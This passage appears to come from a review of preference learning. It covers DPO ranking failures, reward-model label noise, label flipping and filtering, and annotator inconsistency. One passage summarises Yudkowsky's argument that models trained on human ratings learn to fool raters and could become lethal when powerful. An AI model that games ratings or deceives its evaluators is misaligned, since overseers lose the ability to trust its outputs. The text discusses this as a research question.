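With a β of 0.1 and 73% agreement, this raises Δ by about 10. If Δ is −20 for the reference model, even the ideal model still assigns the rejected answer a higher probability. The ranges in the table show how the result depends on β.

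The gap between the models' accuracy and the idealised accuracy is hard to interpret. When all annotators agree, the formula gives an infinite change, so Chen and colleagues replaced a share of 1 with a slightly smaller number. But agreement among a few annotators doesn't prove that nearly everyone would agree, so the idealised figures may be too high. The models may also never have trained on these comparisons, in which case part of the gap comes from poor generalisation.

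A second experiment measured the training comparisons directly. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data with DPO, three times each, and tracked 1,000 of the training comparisons. In one Pythia run, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly had changed to the correct order by the time the validation loss was lowest. The loss had fallen steadily until then, mostly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order. Likelihood rankings improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

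Their theorem explains why. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by c, so that Δ_ref = −c, the likelihood ranking becomes correct exactly when the loss on that comparison falls to −ln σ(βc), which corresponds to a margin of βc. Every comparison starts with a margin of 0, a loss of 0.69 and a push of 0.5. With a β of 0.1, the requirements are:

| c | Margin needed | Loss needed | Push at that point |
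|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

An error of 50 in the reference model is not unusual for a long answer, because Δ sums differences over hundreds of tokens. Correcting it requires the model to predict a single human label with a probability above 99%. Training that stops at the lowest validation loss will rarely reach that probability, for the same reason that a reward model trained for one epoch doesn't fit dissenting labels.

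Correcting more rankings doesn't necessarily make the language model better. Chen and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 preferred Pythia's answers to those of a baseline. Early in training, this win rate and accuracy by likelihood rose together. As the model moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

### What later work changed

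Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation of DPO relies on a hidden assumption that the best language model under the reinforcement learning objective ranks the preferred answer first. This assumption fails when the reference model favours the rejected answer too strongly. DPO can then lower its loss, for example by raising Δ from −20 to −10, while the model still favours the rejected answer. They conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning optimise different objectives in such cases.

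The conclusion goes too far, because the derivation uses only score differences and holds regardless of where the reference model starts. Chen and colleagues' formula gives the same ideal language model for both methods, even when that ideal model ranks the pair wrongly. But Yang and colleagues are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee the correct likelihood ranking. Their alternative adds a constraint that favours the preferred answer regardless of where the reference model starts.

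Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, propose a simpler change to fix the problem, which they call "premature satisfaction". Their method, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative, and otherwise works exactly like DPO. In their example, β is 1, Δ_ref is −3 and Δ_model is −1. The model still favours the rejected answer, but its margin under DPO is already 2, so the push is only 0.12. HyPO changes the margin to −1, which raises the push to 0.73, about six times as strong.

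Choosing a better reference model has limited benefit. Yuan and colleagues tested three reference models based on Llama 3 8B on the training comparisons in UltraFeedback. Even the best, which had already been trained on preferences with a method that uses no reference model, gave the rejected answer the higher likelihood in about 45% of comparisons. Some of these errors may again come from length, because the measure uses the likelihood of the whole answer. They also cite an earlier finding that, after DPO, rankings by likelihood and by implicit reward agree only about half the time, as often as two unrelated rankings would.

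HyPO improved on DPO by an average of 41.2% in relative terms on two benchmarks that compare models' answers. This shows that a stronger training signal on these pairs can improve the answers, but the benchmarks measure win rates, so the figure can't be converted into a share of corrected rankings. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still treats the modest gains in preference accuracy as a sign of a persistent gap, and suggests that the reference model may be partly responsible.

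A model can rank its training pairs correctly by both likelihood and implicit reward and still give bad answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example with three answers, where people slightly prefer A to B and strongly prefer both to C. The reference model writes only A and B, so the training data never includes C. Suppose the reference model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the trained model writes A 9% of the time, B 1%, and C, the worst answer, 90%. The odds of A against B have risen from 1.5 to 9, so the DPO loss has fallen and A ranks above B by both measures.

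## What happens when unfit comparisons are flipped, dropped or fitted harder

If an unfit comparison has the wrong label, reversing the label should improve the reward model. If the annotator chose more or less at random, dropping the comparison should do no harm and may help. If the label follows a pattern the model has not learned, either change removes evidence of that pattern, and the model should predict annotators' choices less accurately. Researchers have tried reversing, dropping and softening such labels, but they often judged the results with another model, which makes these three cases hard to tell apart.

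### Ten reward models trained on the same labels

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* contains the fullest set of these experiments. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on about 153,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and kept another 17,000 for validation. Each model started from Llama 2 7B and made one pass through the same training comparisons in a different random order. They then averaged the ten models' margins for each comparison, and the average was negative for about 25% of the training comparisons.

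Some of the comparisons with the most negative average margins look like obvious labeling mistakes. In one, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer was "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer was a paragraph of sensible advice. The average margin was −5.86, which gives the label a predicted probability of 0.3%. In a comparison with an average near zero, a user wanted help with a running routine, and both answers only asked what kind. At the other extreme, with an average of 9.16, the chosen answer refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplied it.

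As a check on the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation comparisons too. They sorted these by average margin and divided them into groups of 500:

| Validation comparisons | GPT-4 agreed with the human label |
|---|---|
| Most negative margins | 16% |
| Margins near zero | 54% |
| Most positive margins | 96% |

Each group is only about 3% of the validation data, so the 16% agreement applies to the most extreme misfits. Agreement must be higher among the other comparisons with negative margins, since it rises to about 54% as the margin nears zero.

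Next, the researchers split the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation labels. Those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and the other six did clearly better. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths and trained again, validation accuracy rose. They concluded that most of the original labels in those two tenths were incorrect, mainly because annotators had been inconsistent.

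### Why these results don't prove the labels wrong

Training on the lowest fifth would give worse-than-chance accuracy even if every label were an honest report of someone's taste. In the courtesy example, the comparisons with negative margins are the 27 in 100 that favour the curt answer. A new model trained only on those 27 learns that people like curt answers and gets about 27% of new labels right. If the developer reverses those labels, the model learns the opposite and gets about 73% right. Both results follow from selecting comparisons with negative margins, which had already shown that these labels run against the main pattern in the data.

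Using ten models doesn't solve this problem. The models differ only in the order of their training data, so averaging them evens out random differences between runs but doesn't remove any bias from the shared labels or from Llama 2.

GPT-4 is a more independent check, but its agreement rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The reward models had not trained on the validation comparisons, so the size of the gap between two answers' scores didn't depend on which answer the annotator chose. If the annotators had chosen by tossing coins, pairs with a wide gap would have landed at the top or the bottom of the ranking by chance. If GPT-4 preferred the higher-scoring answer in 90% of those pairs, it would have agreed with 90% of the labels at the top and 10% at the bottom. The steep rise in agreement therefore mainly shows that GPT-4 and the reward models prefer the same answers when the gap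 is wide. They may both be right, as they surely are about studying for a test, or they may both favor long, polished answers.

Wang and colleagues give some evidence that GPT-4's judgements are similar to people's. When they evaluated their trained language models, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 93% of the time. Those judgements were probably much easier than the original ones, on which Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers agreed only 63% of the time. A stronger test would have several people relabel a random sample of the unfit comparisons without seeing the old labels or the scores.

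### What reversing labels does to predictions of human choices

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the whole dataset, with and without corrections. Some corrected versions reversed the suspect labels, and another softened them with label smoothing. The uncorrected version did better on the original human labels in the validation set, where its performance peaked after about 4,500 steps, or roughly one epoch. The corrected versions did better overall on GPT-4's labels and on the comparisons where GPT-4 and the human annotator agreed.

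The researchers attribute ordinary training's advantage on the human labels to overfitting to noise, but that can't fully explain better predictions on labels the model had never seen. The model must have learned patterns in what Anthropic's crowdworkers chose, some of which the corrections removed. The models differed mainly on validation comparisons with negative or near-zero margins, which suggests that at least some of the suspect labels follow a pattern.

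A developer might want to remove that pattern. For instance, reversing Chatbot Arena votes for unsafe answers made a reward model safer, but it didn't show that the voters had misreported their preferences. If some labels help predict other people's choices, however, they are not all random errors.

### Dropping comparisons with a second model's help

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular problem in which a developer needs a reward model to find bad labels, but that model has learned from those same labels. If the model also selects its own training data, it tends to keep the comparisons that match its mistakes.

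Their method, collaborative reward modelling, trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the comparisons on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains only on those. With the original labels, this drops the worst-fitting 20% of every batch. Before each epoch, the method also sorts the comparisons from wide margins to narrow ones, so that both models learn the easy cases first. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for three-billion-parameter models trained on Anthropic's data, with the original labels and after the researchers had reversed some at random:

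| Training method | Original labels | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model filters by its own loss | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Sorting without filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models filter, without sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models filter, with sorting | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

On the original labels, sorting alone gains 7 points without dropping any comparisons, and adding the two-model filter gains another 4. A model that filters by its own loss does worse than one that trains on everything in sorted order, probably because it discards good comparisons along with bad ones. A second model helps with this only when the two make different mistakes. Both learn from the same labels, so a bias throughout the dataset will affect them both.

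Accuracy on Anthropic's held-out labels also rose, from 68.1% with ordinary training to 72.4% with the full method. So dropping the worst-fitting comparisons didn't make the model worse at predicting human choices, whereas reversing labels seems to have done so in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. This fits the idea that many of the dropped labels are close to arbitrary, although sorting may account for much of the gain here too.

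### Adding wrong labels on purpose

When researchers reverse labels themselves, they know which ones are wrong. After reversing 40% of the labels, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 40% of comparisons with the highest loss. Reversed labels made up 78% of these comparisons in an ordinary reward model and 83% with collaborative training.

A high loss is weaker evidence of a wrong label when wrong labels are rare. The high-loss group contained 78% of the reversed labels and about 15% of the others. If 10% of labels were wrong and these two rates stayed the same, 37% of the high-loss comparisons would have wrong labels. The rates might be better with cleaner training data, but they might be worse for human mistakes. People presumably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, while random reversals include many easy ones, where a wrong label stands out.

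Random errors also do less damage than one might expect. Suppose annotators choose the better answer with probability p, and a developer then reverses a share f of the labels at random. The better answer now wins with probability

0.5 + (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5),

which stays above one half as long as f is below one half. If p is 0.73 and f is 0.3, the new probability is 0.59. The best gap between the scores shrinks from 1 to 0.37, but the ranking doesn't change. On average, these reversals affect the loss exactly as label smoothing with an ε of 0.3 would. The unfit share rises from 27% to 41% although the model still ranks the answers correctly, so a large unfit share is compatible with a good ranking. The main cost is that the model needs about six times as many comparisons to estimate the preference equally well.

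Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured this loss of accuracy on four datasets, using four starting models with 350 million to seven billion parameters. After they reversed 30% of the labels, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure was 79%, for Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data. The models' probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula predicts.

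Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", which overstates the result because guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it leaves 63%, so the model has lost 7 of its 20 points above chance. The loss can be much larger on clean data. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered dataset, RewardBench accuracy fell from 83.9% to 69.4%. Reversing the same share of labels in Anthropic's data lowered accuracy by less than a point, but that model started closer to chance.

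Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Their data, from HelpSteer2, grades each comparison on seven levels, from much worse through equal to much better, and their reward model learns to predict the grade:

| Share of labels replaced at random | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
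| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

A random grade favours the wrong answer three times in seven, so with half the labels replaced, only about 21% of the comparisons point the wrong way and another 7% are ties. The drop at 25% may be partly chance. In other runs, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted grades up or down by one level, and accuracy varied between 80.8% and 84.6% but did not fall steadily as they shifted more grades.

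### Estimates of how many labels are wrong

If misfit identifies wrong labels, counting misfits should show how many labels are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, made such estimates with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels when a trained model's predictions contradict them strongly enough:

| Dataset | What the annotations record | Share flagged |
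|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm in each answer | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness of each answer | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall rating of each answer | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Which of two answers won | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Which of two Reddit replies won | 47.8% |

These estimates partly measure misfit, because Cleanlab flags a label when a model fails to predict it. Hidden context, limited knowledge and disagreement between annotators all raise the estimates, even if nobody made a mistake. A model that learned nothing from the text would contradict about half of a balanced set of labels, so the 47.8% may mean only that the model could hardly predict Reddit users' preferences.

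The two high estimates also come from the datasets that record only which answer won. Pan and colleagues' reward model learns a label for each answer separately, and their 321,600 items from Anthropic's dataset are exactly twice its 160,800 comparisons. So they apparently labelled every chosen answer as good and every rejected answer as bad. An excellent answer would then be labelled bad if it lost to another excellent answer.

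This alone can produce many flags. Suppose that the two answers in each comparison are independent draws, that annotators always choose the better one, and that a model knows each answer's quality percentile, q. An answer then wins with probability q, so the model's best guess from that answer alone is wrong with probability min(q, 1 − q). Averaged over all percentiles, 25% of the labels would contradict the model's best guess, even though none of them is a mistake.

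Pan and colleagues use the estimates to set up SelectiveRM, a training method based on the assumption that similar answers should have similar labels. The method matches the labels in the data with the model's current predictions. Matching one answer's label with another answer's prediction carries a larger penalty if the two texts differ or if the prediction contradicts the label. The method minimizes the total penalty while matching only a fixed share of the data, equal to one minus the estimated error rate. A label that contradicts the predictions for all similar answers would add a large penalty, so it usually stays unmatched and has no effect on that training step.

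The researchers reversed 20% of the training labels in the three datasets with low estimates, then tested SelectiveRM on them. The mean squared error on untouched test labels fell from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, so the method can reduce the harm from errors inserted at random. But using it with the estimate for Anthropic's data would mean ignoring 39% of the labels, including many from annotators who sincerely prefer something unusual.

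### Using close comparisons differently

Developers often drop comparisons in which the two answers are about equally good. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons are useful if training handles them differently. Their experiments use DPO. Their "margin" is the difference between a language model's ratings of the two answers, so it is never negative, and a small margin means that the comparison is close, not that it is unfit.

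Ordinary DPO gave better results with 5,000 comparisons that had wide rating gaps than with 5,000 that had narrow gaps. When the two answers in a comparison are similar, DPO can lower the probability of both.

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, starts with the comparisons that have the widest gaps and applies DPO to most of UltraFeedback. For the 7,387 comparisons with gaps below 0.5, it instead trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered the win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 20.4% to 16.6%. Using imitation for about half the dataset lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO.

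Imitation doesn't use the rejected answer, so these gains don't show that the labels on close comparisons are right. If both answers are good, a language model can learn from either one. Imitating the rejected answers from the same 7,387 comparisons would show how much the labels matter.

### Whether a closer fit makes a better language model

Training a reward model for more epochs fits more of its training comparisons but often makes it slightly less accurate on new ones. But developers mostly care about the language model that the reward model helps to train, and the reward model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how good that language model will be.

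Correcting the labels did help Wang and colleagues' language models. The one trained with the ordinary reward model drifted rapidly and unevenly from its starting point late in training, while those trained with corrected reward models drifted steadily. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the new models' answers to 100 harmful prompts clearly better, with a smaller improvement on 100 ordinary prompts. However, one method that improved the answers to harmful prompts kept every label and changed only the size of the margin the loss required, so label correction can't explain all of the gain.

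Zhang and colleagues tested the unfit comparisons more directly. They sorted Anthropic's comparisons by how well a reward model fitted them over several epochs, trained new reward models on different groups, and used each to train a language model. GPT-4 then compared the answers with reference answers:

| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost |
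|---|---|---|
| Consistently well fitted | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| All | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| High loss and low accuracy | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Fluctuating loss | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

Leaving out the poorly fitted comparisons produced a better language model, at least as judged by GPT-4. But the high-loss labels can't simply be reversed, because a reward model trained only on them still produced a language model that won more often than it lost on harmlessness. On helpfulness, comparisons with a fluctuating loss hurt performance more than those with a consistently high loss.

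A more accurate reward model can even produce a worse language model, according to Chen, Zhu and colleagues in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024). They saved reward models at many points during training and used them to train three sizes of T5, a small language model, to write long answers to factual questions. The reward models judged relevance, factuality or completeness, and their test accuracy ranged from 44% to 77%. For all three qualities, the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

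The experiment is weak evidence of a general paradox. Other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate, evaluated the final answers. Chen and colleagues also looked for the best result across many combinations of reward model and training length. If many reward models were moderately accurate and only a few were near the top, a moderate one was more likely to produce the best result by luck. Still, the judges described earlier that reasoned before comparing stories were also more accurate but no more useful for training.

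Accuracy leaves out the size of the score differences, which affects how fast a language model learns. Suppose training can adjust the log-probability of each answer separately, before rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. One step of reinforcement learning then changes answer y's value by

η · π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the probability that the language model writes y, r(y) is its score and r̄ is the average score of the answers the model writes. The sum of the squares of these changes is at most η² times the variance of the scores. If the scores of the answers it usually writes hardly vary, the language model hardly changes, however accurate the ranking is. Razin and colleagues proved a more general version in a separate 2025 paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

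For example, suppose a language model writes a fully correct answer 0.01% of the time, a partly correct one 20% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. A reward model that scores these 1, 0.01 and 0 ranks them perfectly, but the variance of its scores is only about 0.0001. Another reward model scores both correct and partly correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. It doesn't distinguish correct answers from partly correct ones, but its variance is 0.16, more than a thousand times higher, and the language model quickly learns from it to avoid wrong answers. After that, the second reward model gives every answer the same score, so it can't improve the language model any further.

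Variance explains only part of Chen and colleagues' results. The reward models that produced the best language models gave more variable scores than the most accurate reward models did for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality.

Wrong labels may also weaken the language model's training. Reversing 30% of labels at random can leave the ranking intact while shrinking a score gap of 1 to 0.37, which cuts the variance of the scores by about 86%. If the developer keeps the same penalty for drifting from the original model, the language model will move less towards the better answers, even though the reward model's accuracy has not changed. Multiplying all the scores by 2.7 would restore the original gap.

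## What the unfit comparisons say about people's values

When Wang and colleagues corrected suspect labels, their language models improved, but their reward models became worse at predicting what annotators chose. Whether a developer should make such corrections depends on why the reward model failed to fit those labels. The labels may be mistakes, in which case the reward model has recovered what people wanted. They may reflect views that a single score leaves out. Many may come from annotators who had no preference but had to choose. Or training may simply have stopped before the model fit them, in which case the failure shows nothing about anyone's values.

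### One comparison, four explanations

Any of these explanations could fit the conversation about shooting at a Chinese flag, from Revel and colleagues, if the label favours the reply that tells the user to stop asking questions and the reward model gives a higher score to the one that suggests another form of self-expression.

The label could be a mistake if the worker was supposed to pick the more harmful reply but forgot and picked the better one. Or the worker may have wanted the assistant to end any conversation about shooting, even rudely, while most other workers prefer politeness. The worker may also have had no preference, since neither reply answers the question. Or most people may agree with the label, but the model saw it only once, which was too little to overcome a general rule against curt refusals.

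In each case the dataset contains the same label and the reward model gives it the same negative margin. Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, stopping training early leaves mistakes, minority views and arbitrary choices all unfitted.

### Mistakes that cancel out and mistakes that don't

A reward model can learn what annotators prefer despite their mistakes if they broadly want the same thing and their errors are random, because random errors mostly cancel out over many comparisons. Some of the unfit labels are clearly slips. In one, the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying.

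The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who rate AI outputs make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings must predict the errors too. A model that fitted the ratings perfectly would give high scores to answers that fool people. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI system powerful enough to maximise such ratings perfectly would kill the people giving them. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a published dialogue, quotes and debates this argument.

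When annotators share a systematic error, the labels a reward model fails to fit can be the correct ones. Suppose 100 comparisons each pair a confident false answer with a hesitant correct one, and annotators choose the false answer in 80 of them. The reward model learns to prefer confidence and fails to fit the 20 correct labels. Removing those labels to clean the data makes it worse. If annotators choose the false answer in all 100, the model fits every label and the unfit share is zero. Once most labels reflect the same mistake, the unfit share falls as the mistake becomes more common.

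The participants in the dialogue disagree about how harmful this would be. One asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should cause a catastrophe rather than some lost value. The other replies that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that people's ratings are sometimes very far from what they want. For example, how happy people say they are during an activity often differs from how happy they remember being. Queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory.

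The sceptical participant suggests that a huge and varied set of examples might specify a concept like happiness on every dimension that matters. The other agrees that an AI system would probably learn something close to the human concept, but expects training on ratings to make it pursue high ratings rather than happiness. This part of the debate concerns systems far more capable than a reward model. The numbers are impressions rather than measurements.

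The argument about labels doesn't depend on those assumptions. Bai and colleagues' reward model already scored some polished but misleading answers above an honest admission of ignorance. Neither training accuracy nor held-out accuracy can reveal an error that most annotators share, because both are measured against the annotators' labels. Finding such an error requires outside information, such as an expert's check of the facts.

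### Views that a single score leaves out

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats a reward model as a voting rule. If annotators want different things, any single score has to contradict some annotators' preferences, and the training method determines whose. Bradley–Terry training approximates the Borda count, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say that the Borda count rewards blandness. We would therefore expect many unfit labels to come from people who chose a distinctive answer over a safe one.

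The same share of unfit labels can be concentrated among some annotators or spread across all of them. If 27% of labels are unfit, the reward model could be contradicting the same 27% of annotators every time, because they hold unusual views on everything, or contradicting each annotator about a quarter of the time, because everyone holds unusual views on some subjects. Most people would probably find the even spread fairer, but Anthropic's published comparisons don't identify the annotators, so outside researchers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

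A developer can also lower the unfit share by keeping only the majority's choice when several people judge each comparison. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Fewer labels then conflict with the reward model, but the people in the minority still don't get what they wanted.

### Unfit labels can belong to the majority

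The views left out can even belong to the majority, as in the earlier example where training ranked B above A although 60% of annotators preferred A. Adding a near-duplicate answer can have the same effect. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% prefer B to A. With only these two answers, the reward model ranks A first and contradicts 40% of the labels. Now add a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B:

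| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, paraphrase of B |
| 40% | B, paraphrase of B, A |

If every pair is compared equally often, A wins an average of 1.2 of its two comparisons and B wins 1.4. Bradley–Terry training now ranks B first, and 60% of the labels comparing A with B are unfit, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They propose correcting for this by giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

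A reward model can even contradict everyone. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can happen when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when a developer trains only the final layer. A simple example has two groups of annotators, who value each extra unit of warmth and detail as follows:

| Share of annotators | Value of warmth | Value of detail | Value of one more unit of both |
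|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 40% | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fitted reward model | 0.20 | −0.41 | −0.20 |

Every annotator prefers an answer with more of both detail and warmth. But suppose that nearly all the training comparisons are between answers that differ by either one unit of detail or two units of warmth. The more detailed answer wins 40% of the time, so the fitted weight on detail is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 per unit. The warmer answer wins 60% of the time, but the log-odds of 0.41 are spread over two units, so the weight on warmth is only 0.20 per unit. The model therefore gives a lower score to an answer with one more unit of each, even though every annotator prefers it.

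*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the theorem also covers majority preferences, and Halpern and colleagues cite an extension to richer kinds of reward model. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), a rule based on Copeland's method avoids both failures for weighted sums, but some desirable rankings are impossible to express as a weighted sum or even a polynomial. These results show what can happen in constructed cases, but not how often real reward models contradict a majority.

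### Whose labels fit worst

No published study seems to have measured how the unfit share differs between groups of annotators. Verhoeven and colleagues came closest. They found that reward models were unusually bad at predicting the choices of people with no more than a secondary education, though this may have been due to how the researchers recruited those people. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that developers disclose little about who annotated most preference datasets, which makes the question hard to study.

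*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models' content moderation judgements with those of annotators from different backgrounds. Model profiles built from any of three datasets were least like annotators who were young, male or from Sub-Saharan Africa, and most like those who were aged 30 to 50, female or from Oceania. With a fourth dataset, the closest groups varied by model. The study suggests whose labels reward models might fit badly, but it didn't measure this because it tested language models rather than reward models.

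*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that a public reward model's accuracy on a test of social bias varied significantly with the group that a question described. This finding concerns the groups described in the questions, not the groups that annotators belong to. A reward model could treat every described group equally and still mispredict the choices of annotators from one of them.

### Labels with no preference behind them

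Explaining an unfit comparison as a mistake or a minority view assumes that the annotator had a preference to express. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. This would explain why people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher rating, and why a 90% survival rate sounds better than a 10% mortality rate.

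Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to preference data. They distinguish four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM in which one person rated the same answer more than once on a 100-point scale:

| Kind of response | What the annotator does | Answer and its ratings | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no preference but responds anyway | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
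| Constructed preference | Forms a judgement from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the task and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the answer or the task | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63, 85 | Train on it and represent disagreement |

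Four consistency tests have been proposed for identifying genuine preferences. Asking the same question again later detects non-attitudes. Changing the wording but not the meaning detects constructed preferences. Reversing the order of the answers detects people who aren't reading carefully. Asking several questions about the same value shows whether a person has a coherent position on it. Genuine preferences should largely pass all four.

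None of these tests can detect when annotators understand the task differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can still answer consistently. To detect the difference, researchers have to ask annotators how they interpret the question, or check statistically whether the same item works differently for different groups.

### What the consistency tests found

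In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of identical answers from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These numbers don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers left out every repeat that differed by less than 15 points, and those would include most of the stable preferences. The researchers also used their own judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the answer, and on that basis classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

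The paper also reports that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting ratings to 56% of similar pairs. But the researchers matched these pairs by prompt and not by answer, and it isn't inconsistent to rate different answers differently. They began their search for the 44 cases with 135 pairs that had identical prompts, and 70 of those pairs had different answers. Ratings can also change without any change in preferences, as when a person rates everything 30 points lower on a bad day but still ranks the answers in the same order.

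To test the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. In three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

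Average ratings of the two reactor prompts were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction. For a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, the averages were 48 and 49, although 22% of individual ratings differed by more than 30 points. These differences cancelled out, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than an effect of wording.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

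Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure consistency, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance in random groups of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings within a theme are no more alike than ratings picked at random.

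Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm was above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, flipped the majority for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11.

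The paper doesn't explain how these counts give 18.6%. If the figure combines both counts, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority on only about 11% of them. If it covers only the 17, there were about 91 prompts. The procedure also removes half of the annotators, and the paper doesn't report how many majorities would flip after removing a random half.

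More fundamentally, the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their judgements. Someone who rates a request for graphic details of self-harm as dangerous and a question about how to prevent it as harmless has a wide spread within the theme because the requests differ. An annotator who rates nearly everything about self-harm close to 100 has a narrow spread and a high average. Annotators counted as consistent could therefore appear stricter even if everyone's preferences were genuine, and removing the others would exclude people who make finer distinctions. The result is good evidence that the majority depends on who votes, but weak evidence that many votes expressed no preference.

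Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that inconsistent annotators are simply inattentive by noting that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predict inconsistency. Another objection is that a better statistical model of noise could handle all four kinds of response. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, but argue that a general noise model can't distinguish this from having no preference. They leave open whether removing inconsistent responses would improve a reward model.

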